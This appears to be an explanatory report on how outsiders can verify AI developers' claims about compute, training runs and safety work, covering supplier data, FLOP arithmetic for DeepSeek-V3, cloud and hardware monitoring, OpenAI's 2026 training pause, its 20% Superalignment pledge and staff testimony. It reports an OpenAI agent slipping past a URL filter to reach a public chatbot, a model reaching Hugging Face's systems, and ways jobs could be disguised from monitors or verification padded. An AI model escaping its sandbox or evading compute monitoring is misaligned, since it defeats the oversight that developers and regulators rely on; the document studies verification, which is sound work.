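Shared clouds also make it unclear whose compute to count. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own machines, and Epoch AI thinks these may amount to as much as 25% of OpenAI's total compute. They belong in an estimate of how many people rely on OpenAI's models, but not in a check of a claim about research or training, because OpenAI can't use them for research.

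Smuggled chips don't appear under their real owner. Nvidia's accounts show the first sale, and Epoch AI doesn't explicitly model the chips that smugglers then take into mainland China, so Chinese developers may have more computing power than estimated. This is probably a minor source of error for the five largest American developers, which don't need to buy through smugglers.

Researchers could narrow some of these gaps by phoning people who used to work in the industry. A retired installer could explain how long a rack of servers usually takes to start running after delivery, and whether the industry normally quotes power with or without cooling. A former cloud salesman could describe the usual discount for a five-year contract. Neither would have to reveal secrets or mention a particular customer, and their answers would improve the numbers that Epoch AI now has to guess.

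### Suppliers with a stake in the answer

Suppliers have a stake in the developers they give information about. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, have invested in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these companies might put their own needs first, or learn from its use of their machines how to compete against it.

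Some suppliers also help with financing. Epoch AI explains that investors lend the money for Anthropic's chips up front, and that Broadcom and Google reduce the risk that those investors won't be paid. If Anthropic needed fewer chips than it had ordered, both companies could lose money as well as a customer, so their executives have a strong reason to say that demand is enormous.

The conflict of interest weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. A supplier's opinion that a developer is "growing faster than anyone expected" is very weak evidence. The supplier's reported revenue from that developer is stronger evidence, because auditors look at it. Remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve particular attention. Saying that Anthropic had postponed an order would hurt Broadcom, so a Broadcom manager would rarely say it and would have little reason to make it up.

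Even an honest cloud provider may misread its own records. Anthropic has built software that moves jobs among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips at different providers. If Anthropic's use of Amazon's machines fell by a tenth, Amazon couldn't tell whether Anthropic was doing less work or had moved some of it to Google. A checker who spoke only to Amazon could wrongly report that Anthropic had slowed down.

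Anthropic is also starting to rely less on the big clouds. Around the end of September 2026 it began signing leases for its own data centres, and it expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent on them over five years. Other companies will find the land and power and manage the sites. As these sites open, the disclosures of Amazon, Google and Microsoft will cover a smaller part of Anthropic's computing, and anyone estimating the total will have to identify the new landlords and check whether they publish accounts.

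## Testing a claim about a training run

Even a complete list of a developer's landlords and chips would not show how the developer used the chips. A claim about a single training run is easier to check in one respect, because the developer sometimes publishes enough numbers for a checker to test them against one another before contacting anyone.

### Two ways to count the same run

The first formula counts the arithmetic that the model needed:

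FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. When a model processes one token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, so the true number is usually a little higher.

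The second formula counts the arithmetic that the chips did:

FLOP = chips × paper speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that it achieves during a job. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and sometimes a machine breaks and the whole job has to restart.

If a developer gives the number of parameters, tokens and chips and the training time, the only unknown is utilisation, which the checker can find by setting the two formulas equal. Utilisation above 100% is impossible, and above 60% would be hard to believe. Very low utilisation may mean that the chips were also doing something the developer didn't mention.

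OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish all these numbers for their best models, so the test seldom applies to the companies that matter most. The best-known case involves a Chinese developer.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion of them for any one token, so only the 37 billion count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

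6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, cites the other half of the claim: 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, at an estimated cost of $5.576 million. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. The main stage of training took 2.664 million of those hours, according to a passage that Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes from DeepSeek. So each chip must have averaged

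3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second.

That is 17% of the chip's theoretical maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic. The maximum is half as high with 16-bit numbers, so the same work would be 35% of it, and neither figure is surprising.

A comparison with Meta makes the claim look even less surprising. Willison points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on a similar amount of text. Meta's model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 does, so the first formula gives it 11 times the FLOP. Meta's chips averaged about 328 trillion operations per second, slightly fewer than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek saved chip-hours by designing a model that needs less arithmetic per token, rather than by getting 11 times as much out of each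 chip. Anyone who accepts Meta's numbers therefore has little reason to doubt DeepSeek's.

The test can miss large understatements, though. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 hours, the implied utilisation would have been 92% of the 8-bit speed, which is too high to believe. If it had claimed 1.3 million hours, half the real figure, utilisation would have been about 35%, which is high for a run of this kind but possible. A developer can also use the formulas to invent numbers that are consistent with each other.

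So the checker still wants outside evidence for each input. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but outsiders can't count the training tokens. The chip-hours are no easier to check. The passage in Interconnects describes training on DeepSeek's "own cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs", so no cloud provider has a second set of records.

The training speed is more promising to test. DeepSeek reported using 180,000 H800 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second on each chip. An outside laboratory could rent a few hundred H100s, build a model to the same published design and measure its training speed for an afternoon. H100s have faster connections than H800s, so they should do at least as well. If good engineers fell far short of 1,540 tokens per second, that would count against the claim, and DeepSeek would have no way to influence the result.

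### What $5.6 million pays for

The cost figure is the 2.788 million GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It is what renting the chips for the final training run would have cost. DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the cost of building the company's AI. In January 2025, as DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in America, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day.

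DeepSeek didn't rent its chips. Buying 2,048 of them at roughly $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure, before servers or a building. Analysts at SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this, and a supply-side estimate for a company that buys chips under export controls could easily be far off.

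The estimate and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure can both be true, although people used the estimate to argue that DeepSeek had lied. With 50,000 chips, DeepSeek could have used 4% of them for V3 for two months and the rest for failed experiments, other models and customers. A developer's total spending includes failed runs, which make up most of a research department's work.

DeepSeek had a reason to publicise the smaller number. Interconnects warns that the story a company wants to tell about its compute affects how it reports the figures, and DeepSeek's story was that it did more with less. No one has shown the claim to be inaccurate, but it covered less than most readers wanted to know.

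The figure may also leave out work that other companies paid for. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The first formula can't detect distillation because it counts tokens the same way whether a person or a rival's model wrote them, and chip counts can't detect it either. The American developers have the best records, because they can see which accounts asked their models millions of questions, but they compete with DeepSeek and have an interest in the answer. Even if the accusation is right, it doesn't establish how much V3 in particular relied on American models' outputs.

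### Why capacity can't rule a run out

Regulators care about the size of a training run because several rules apply only above a certain number of FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. The US executive order that President Trump revoked set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Training V3 took a third of the EU threshold, and training Llama 3.1 405B took more than three times that threshold. A developer that wants to avoid such rules might say that it has trained nothing above the threshold.

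It is tempting to test that with an estimate of the developer's chips. For any of the largest companies this fails completely. Take Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and suppose that half of them worked as one cluster at 30% utilisation:

870,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 30% ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

At that speed, a run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 2.2 days. At the low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fleet, it takes 3.1 days, so a better estimate would make no difference.

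OpenAI couldn't really run half its fleet as one cluster, because the chips are spread over many sites with several owners. But it wouldn't need to, since 32,000 H100s, less than 2% of what it had, can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two months at the same utilisation.

A training run can use far fewer chips than the developer's cluster contains. In 2024 Meta said it was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. The following year it reported training Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000 chips. An outsider who had counted the cluster correctly but assumed the largest model used all of it would have overestimated the number of chips by a factor of three.

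Capacity is much more useful for refuting boasts. If a company with 50,000 H100-equivalents says it completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run in a month, the claim is false, because those chips could have done only a quarter of that even at their full rated speed. Small developers that want investors do sometimes exaggerate, so this is worth checking, but safety claims are more often denials.

### What a cloud provider can see

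A cloud provider knows more about a customer than the number of chips it uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how regulators could use cloud companies as intermediaries, describes what providers record about their customers, based partly on interviews with providers.

| Record | What it reveals about a job | Can the tenant disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | The largest run that was possible | Hardly, because the bill depends on it |
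| Power draw, and traffic between machines | Whether the job looks like training or like serving customers | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are (some providers only) | Roughly how much arithmetic the job did | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and settings | Which model it was, and what for | No need, because the provider normally can't look |

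In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular bursts, and send little to the internet. During inference, when a model is serving users, requests arrive from outside all the time, with more during the day. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that cloud providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference, and could estimate a job's total FLOP, mostly with data they already have. But they can't currently verify which model a customer trained or what data it used without looking at confidential material.

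Later work gives less reason for optimism when tenants want to hide something. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that classifying jobs from outside signs such as power consumption will be difficult. It would be easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn what each kind of job looks like on that cluster. The paper is concerned with hostile governments. An American company that pays for every hour of computing is less likely to slow down its training to confuse Microsoft's engineers, but it might if a law relied on their report.

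The distinction between training and inference is also getting harder to draw, even when the tenant is honest. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. A cluster doing this work may alternate between the two patterns or show both at once on different machines. The optimistic findings of 2024 were about pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

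Encryption will hide more of the content. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes "confidential computing", in which the chip protects a customer's data even from the machine's owner. At the time, Nvidia's version didn't yet cover jobs that ran on several chips, and Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers. A provider could still measure how much data moved and when.

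The main barrier for an outside checker is the cloud company's contract with its customer. Cloud companies share customer records for reasons such as complying with a legal demand or preventing fraud, but a university researcher's request doesn't fall under either of these. She can still ask a retired engineer what a training job usually looks like on a monitoring screen, which helps her judge what a provider could find out if a regulator asked.

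### Compute accounting

Compute accounting is a stronger method. It starts from a registry of every job, like the log that Dean and Larsen propose. In the version that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes, another party verifies the entries, and the data centre must then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If an inspector verifies 90% of the registry, 7.2 million hours remain, enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation. That is too little for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but enough to train DeepSeek-V3 twice, so verifying 90% rules out the larger run that month but falls far short of ruling out one the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The length of the inspection also matters, because a developer could spread the forbidden run over a year of unverified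 chip-hours.

The inspector can verify an entry by rerunning part of the job it records. Developers regularly save copies of the model's parameters during training. She picks one at random, resumes training on the data that came next, and compares the result with the next saved copy. A developer that faked the job would have to fake every step convincingly, because it can't know which one she will choose. However, rerunning even a small part of a frontier run takes a lot of compute, and both sides have to trust the machine that does it. No such machine exists yet for checks between rival governments.

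Padding is a subtler problem. A developer could declare that a real job took a million chip-hours when it needed only 700,000, and use the other 300,000 for something else. Repeating a few steps would show that the job was real, but to catch the padding, the inspector has to know how fast it should have run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists modelling this among the open research problems. It also considers power meters and taps on the network cables, which could show whether the cluster's total activity matches the registry.

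Special hardware could make the registry harder to fake. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If someone tampers with the case, a separate detection system wipes the secret key that the chip uses to sign its records. Many such processors could combine their records and certify that training a model took less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. They could also certify that nobody had trained a model above the threshold on a given set of chips, a negative claim of the kind that other methods handle badly.

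The certificate would cover only the chips in the set. A developer with a second, ordinary cluster could do the forbidden run there and truthfully produce a clean certificate for the first. Someone would still have to find out how many chips the developer had in total, so estimates from suppliers would remain useful even if the hardware worked perfectly.

It is some way from working perfectly. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* guessed in 2024 that one design could be developed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips, but most of the methods it surveys still needed years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that a determined government could get around the technical layers until that research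 makes substantial progress.

These papers set a very high standard because they assume that a state is using all its resources to cheat. A rougher check on a company is possible without new hardware. The cloud providers' bills show the total hours, and the developer's log records how it used them. An auditor in the developer's office can then select a few dozen jobs, look at the code and watch someone repeat a small part of each. According to the 2024 paper, physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The developer would have to agree to the audit, or a law would have to require it to.

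### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had stopped training its best models, but no one has announced such an audit of that claim.

On 20 September, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run was searching what should have been a stored, offline copy of the web. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the system that filters web addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and wrote that it had "subsequently decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar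 Digital, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

The usual short version, that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, runs two decisions together. On the 20th it stopped one run. The wider pause came later, possibly as late as the 25th, in which case it lasted about six days. "Most capable" is also vague. During an earlier pause that summer, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports, smaller training runs and evaluations went on while the largest reinforcement learning runs waited. A checker would need something more like this:

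> From 25 September to 1 October, no job changed the parameters of any OpenAI model more capable than the best one on sale.

OpenAI might reject that wording, but at least a source could know whether it was false.

Power data would be the easiest evidence to get, but it is close to useless for testing this claim. Suppose the paused jobs ran on Blackwell chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. At about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt, these chips would draw 83 megawatts, roughly 4% of the power OpenAI used at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of whatever it used by September. The ordinary difference between day and night could hide a drop of that size. If the jobs had a building to themselves, the electricity company would easily notice the drop, but only if the chips then stood idle.

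The chips freed by the pause probably didn't sit idle. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so it had a use for every chip it could free when the pause came nine days later. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, notes that the pause applied only to internal research and that ChatGPT and the paid interface for developers carried on as normal. OpenAI could also have given the chips to safety researchers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety during the summer pause.

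Steady power use would therefore be about as likely if OpenAI had paused as if it hadn't. A sharp drop on the dates of the claimed pause would be decent evidence for it, since companies don't often switch off expensive machines for a week, though a fault or maintenance could also cause such a drop.

Given the shortage, customers might have noticed looser limits, quicker answers or a reopened Pro plan in the last week of September if OpenAI had moved a lot of chips to serving them. These changes would be weak evidence, because new data centres could have had the same effect. The shortage also suggests that the pause cost OpenAI less than it sounded, because the company could earn money from the chips in the meantime.

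Bills are even less informative than power use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long-term contracts. Many such contracts charge for reserved capacity whether or not the customer uses it, and a pause of a week or two fits within one monthly invoice. An accountant at Oracle might therefore see no sign of a pause in the September bill.

A provider's engineers would have much better evidence. If a cluster changed around 25 September from constant load and heavy internal traffic to a load that followed the working day, and changed back around 1 October, OpenAI very likely did stop something large. The engineers still couldn't tell whether the model was among the "most capable". Reinforcement learning would also make the evidence harder to interpret, and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes the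 resumed work as reinforcement learning.

KSL also reports that on Friday 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training, about three weeks after the restart date that Radar Digital gives. If OpenAI said nothing earlier, the delay allows a fairer test than most, because an engineer or analyst who kept daily records in early October didn't know when training had restarted and couldn't have adjusted the records to match. A change in those records on 1 October would be stronger evidence than the recollection of someone who has since read the date in the news.

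OpenAI's researchers could answer best. Anyone whose job stopped knows when it stopped, and it would be hard to continue a large run in secret while hundreds of colleagues waited for their own work to restart. A checker would have to wait until some of these researchers had left the company.

For now, OpenAI's claimed pause is easier to disprove than to confirm. It would cast serious doubt on the claim if one provider's records showed a single job running on tens of thousands of chips, with heavy internal traffic and no break between 18 September and 3 October.

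## Interviewing former employees and contractors about safety work

A researcher whose job stopped during OpenAI's September pause will remember it, even if the bills and power readings show nothing. Staff also know how many chips their team requested and received, how long a test was supposed to last and how long it ran, and which objections a manager overruled before a launch. Suppliers see almost none of this. But staff accounts are also the hardest to evaluate, because nearly all staff have something to gain or lose from what they say.

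### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the compute commitment twice. The opening paragraph introduces the team and says the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, OpenAI promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. There it calls the team its main bet in basic research, but adds that it expects many teams to contribute.

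Ten months later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people who said the team never received close to 20%. He describes them only as familiar with the team's work. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both, so presumably some still worked at OpenAI.

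The sources said that OpenAI set each team's computing budget every quarter, and that a team with a new project could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. They said leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions, according to the sources. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports the sources, though he didn't say that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

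Six people is a good number for a team of only about 25. They disagreed only about the timing of the shortage. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had been there from the start. The disagreement is mildly reassuring, because people who had agreed on a story beforehand would probably have agreed on the dates too.

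Five senators wrote to OpenAI asking what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing to safety research or, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was (Office of Senator Brian Schatz). OpenAI answered in August 2024 that it would continue to uphold the 20% promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). In a post quoted by NDTV, Altman restated the promise as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company".

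OpenAI's version has some support, since the company said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But those teams were to contribute to aligning superintelligence, and the announcement described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. If ordinary safety work on ChatGPT also counts, 20% is much easier to reach.

The denominator is a bigger problem, because "secured to date" fixes it at whatever OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The closest public figure is the 0.2 GW that OpenAI disclosed for the end of that year. A fifth of that is 0.04 GW, or about 2% of the 1.9 GW the company had two years later. Someone who remembers the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computers therefore expects about ten times as much compute as someone who reads it literally. The literal amount could be larger, though, because "secured" may include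 capacity that OpenAI had ordered but couldn't yet use.

It is also unclear how OpenAI meant to spread the 20% over four years. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team, and gave three possible readings. Here is what they would mean if OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips, with the third filled in to add up to the same total as the second:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
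|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mostly in the last year | 10 | 20 | 20 | 150 |

A team with 30 chips in its first year would be far behind on the first reading of the pledge, somewhat behind on the second, and ahead on the third. On the third reading, nobody can show before July 2027 that OpenAI broke the pledge.

Kahn's report is good evidence that the team got much less than most readers of the announcement expected. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its literal promise, because the sources mostly saw one team's share. Someone who helped set the quarterly budgets would know the total, so a checker should look for that person first. The checker should also ask people who worked on products whether their flex requests succeeded. If leaders refused nearly everyone, the refusals show that chips were scarce and are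 weaker evidence of how OpenAI ranked safety.

### Rushed tests

Time is easier to ask about than compute, because everyone counts days the same way. Grassley (2024), in a letter to Altman, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had sped through its tests of GPT-4o to meet the company's own May 2024 launch date. According to The Decoder, press reports about OpenAI's safety practices also prompted a letter from senators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to them that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process".

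Kwon's sentence is too vague to check, and the accusation needs more detail too, since a shorter test isn't always a worse one. A team that has automated its tests may do in three days what used to take three weeks. A former tester could say how many days the plan allowed, how many the team got, and which tests it dropped or cut short as a result. If it dropped none, the rush may have tired the staff without making the testing much worse.

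### Testimony in the Musk trial

In spring 2026, several people with firsthand knowledge of OpenAI testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls its rival SpaceXAI, alleged that it had abandoned its charitable mission.

Murati's evidence was the most specific about safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. In a video deposition, she said he had not been telling the truth. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026) adds that she had checked with Kwon, then the general counsel, and his account didn't match Altman's.

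Murati heard both men, so she is a first-hand witness to the mismatch between their accounts. But she knew only from Kwon what the lawyers had decided, and Altman could have misunderstood them instead of lying. DW reports that when Musk's lawyer later asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so". Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, but she doesn't seem to have been helping Musk's side. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, she also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives.

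A witness who lies in court can go to prison, while an anonymous source who lies to a reporter risks very little. The other side's lawyer can also question the witness in front of the jury. Courts can compel testimony from people who would never return a checker's call, and a confidentiality agreement normally doesn't excuse them. Lawyers can also question witnesses about documents. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyer questioned Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a 2017 entry in his private journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Evidence given in open court is public, so even an investor can use it.

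Brockman also testified about compute. Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026) compares his $50 billion figure with one from an unnamed source, who said in February that OpenAI aimed to spend about $600 billion in total through 2030. If the $600 billion includes 2026, it leaves $550 billion for the following four years, or nearly $140 billion a year. The two figures don't contradict each other, but a checker should trust Brockman's more because he is named, he knows the budget, and the period he spoke about ends this month, so OpenAI's accounts will soon show whether he was right.

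Brockman's figure of $50 billion for 2026 implies that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing faster than before. Its reported cloud bill grew 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, and another such increase would bring it to about $39 billion in 2026. But the $50 billion is a forecast, and a wrong forecast isn't perjury if the witness believed it. His statement that computing cost about $30 million in 2017 is firmer because it concerns the past. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) links the increase both to developing models and to serving more users, so the total doesn't show how much goes to research, let alone to safety.

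People can misremember events even when they testify under oath. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team that studied the risks of human-level AI, testified about why she left OpenAI. According to the Mendocino Voice (2026), she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and also disband Superalignment. Kahn had reported the end of Superalignment in May of that year. Campbell or the reporter may have conflated the two events. A transcript would show which of them did, and anyone relying on the date should get one.

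She was otherwise a good witness. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her testimony that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India, through its search engine Bing, before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it. She said the model wasn't a huge risk but the precedent concerned her. Under cross-examination she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called. Musk's own lawyers had called her, so the concession suggests she was honest. But it is weak evidence about xAI, and she herself called it a "speculative opinion".

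Other testimony was about what should follow if the allegations were true. The governance expert David Schizer said that a board couldn't accept the release of a model without a safety review, but he was assuming facts that Musk's lawyer still had to prove, so his testimony isn't evidence that a review was skipped. Schizer estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case.

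KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury found for OpenAI. The jury was deciding Musk's claims about the charity, so its verdict is little help in judging whether Murati was right. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive document in the first two weeks of evidence, and quotes the judge saying the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". A checker who reads the transcripts must also decide whom to believe, but can at least read what the other witnesses said about the same meeting.

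### The firings and resignations of 2026

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident in which one of its models reached Hugging Face's systems. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

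Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the incident. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

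Korbak and OpenAI could both be partly right. If he sent METR something that needed approval first, he might call it his job while the company called it a breach. METR knows what it received and when, and OpenAI knows which rule it thinks he broke, so the disputed facts are on file. Wang's case should be even easier to check. She says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, but that the company had given her the access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Such a request normally leaves a dated record.

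The three wrote in an open letter that the way OpenAI handled the firings was making current employees "afraid to speak". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. The firings add three well-informed people to the former staff a checker can interview, but they also give current staff a reason to keep quiet.

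Other people left by choice, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a series of posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the chief executives of frontier developers called for a slowdown in the following days. They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, so the company's view of the danger didn't sound very far from Coxon's.

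The statements that Huamani quotes are judgements and forecasts. They may well be right, but a checker can't compare them with a system card, so Murati's few words about one model and one review are more useful. According to the headline on Fortune's copy of the story, Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon spent three years at Anthropic, but according to Huamani's text, he spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Anyone interviewing him should ask for the dates of each job, because otherwise something he saw at OpenAI could be mistaken for evidence about Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) later reported that he was due to give formal testimony to the City Council in October alongside representatives of large AI companies.

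David Robinson, who left OpenAI at about the same time as the three researchers, may know more about self-reports than any of them. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he led transparency work on the safety team and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. That is a recommendation, whereas a checker would want to hear how OpenAI decided what to leave out of its published reports, as far as he is free to explain it.

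The most recent accounts are also the vaguest. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report, says that staff at both companies fear their newest internal models are too powerful to use safely and accuse managers of putting the race with competitors first. These claims have passed through two newsrooms, which is a good reason to look for someone who can describe a particular test and what managers did with the result.

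### Testers, labellers and builders

Contractors have usually seen less than employees, but they often have a clearer record of what they saw. An outside tester knows when it had access and which requests the developer refused, such as a version without safeguards or another week of access. A system card is unlikely to list those refusals. The three fired researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving METR less access, and METR is the right organisation to ask whether that has happened.

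Data-labelling workers follow instructions that the developer sends through an outsourcing firm, and those instructions are evidence of what the developer rewarded. If a developer says it trained its model to admit when it is unsure, an interviewer could help test that claim by asking these workers whether they were told to mark down false confidence or to give confident answers higher marks.

Labellers can support a safety claim as well as undermine it. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the firm Sama and taking home less than $2 an hour, to label descriptions of violence and abuse. Documents and workers' accounts in the story also showed that OpenAI had put effort into a tool for detecting toxic content, and the company confirmed this. The workers couldn't say how well the finished tool worked, since they only supplied examples for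 it.

A labeller sees one project out of many, often under a code name that hides the client. The developer may change the instructions a week later or throw the labels away. One worker's account therefore shows what a developer asked for at one time, and accounts from several workers in different months are needed to establish a regular practice. Labellers may also depend on the same firm for their next project, so it is safer to ask how grading generally works than what one client wanted.

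Construction workers can say the least about safety work. An electrician can say when a data hall opened but not what research goes on in it. A possible exception is when a developer announces a separate building or an isolated network for its most dangerous experiments, because the workers who installed it could confirm that it exists.

### Asking about what people saw

Kenneth Fisher's first attempt at scuttlebutt failed because he didn't know what to ask. The usual mistake with former safety staff is to begin by asking for their opinion. Most have already given it many times, and once they repeat it they tend to pick memories that fit it.

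| Question about an opinion | Question about something the person saw |
|---|---|
| Did the company take safety seriously? | When did your team last ask for more chips, and what answer did it get? |
| Was the testing rushed? | When did the plan say testing would end, and when did it end? |
| Did managers ignore warnings? | Were you present when someone objected to a launch? Who decided, and what happened next? |
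| Did the published report mislead people? | Which sentence would you have changed, and did you propose the change at the time? |

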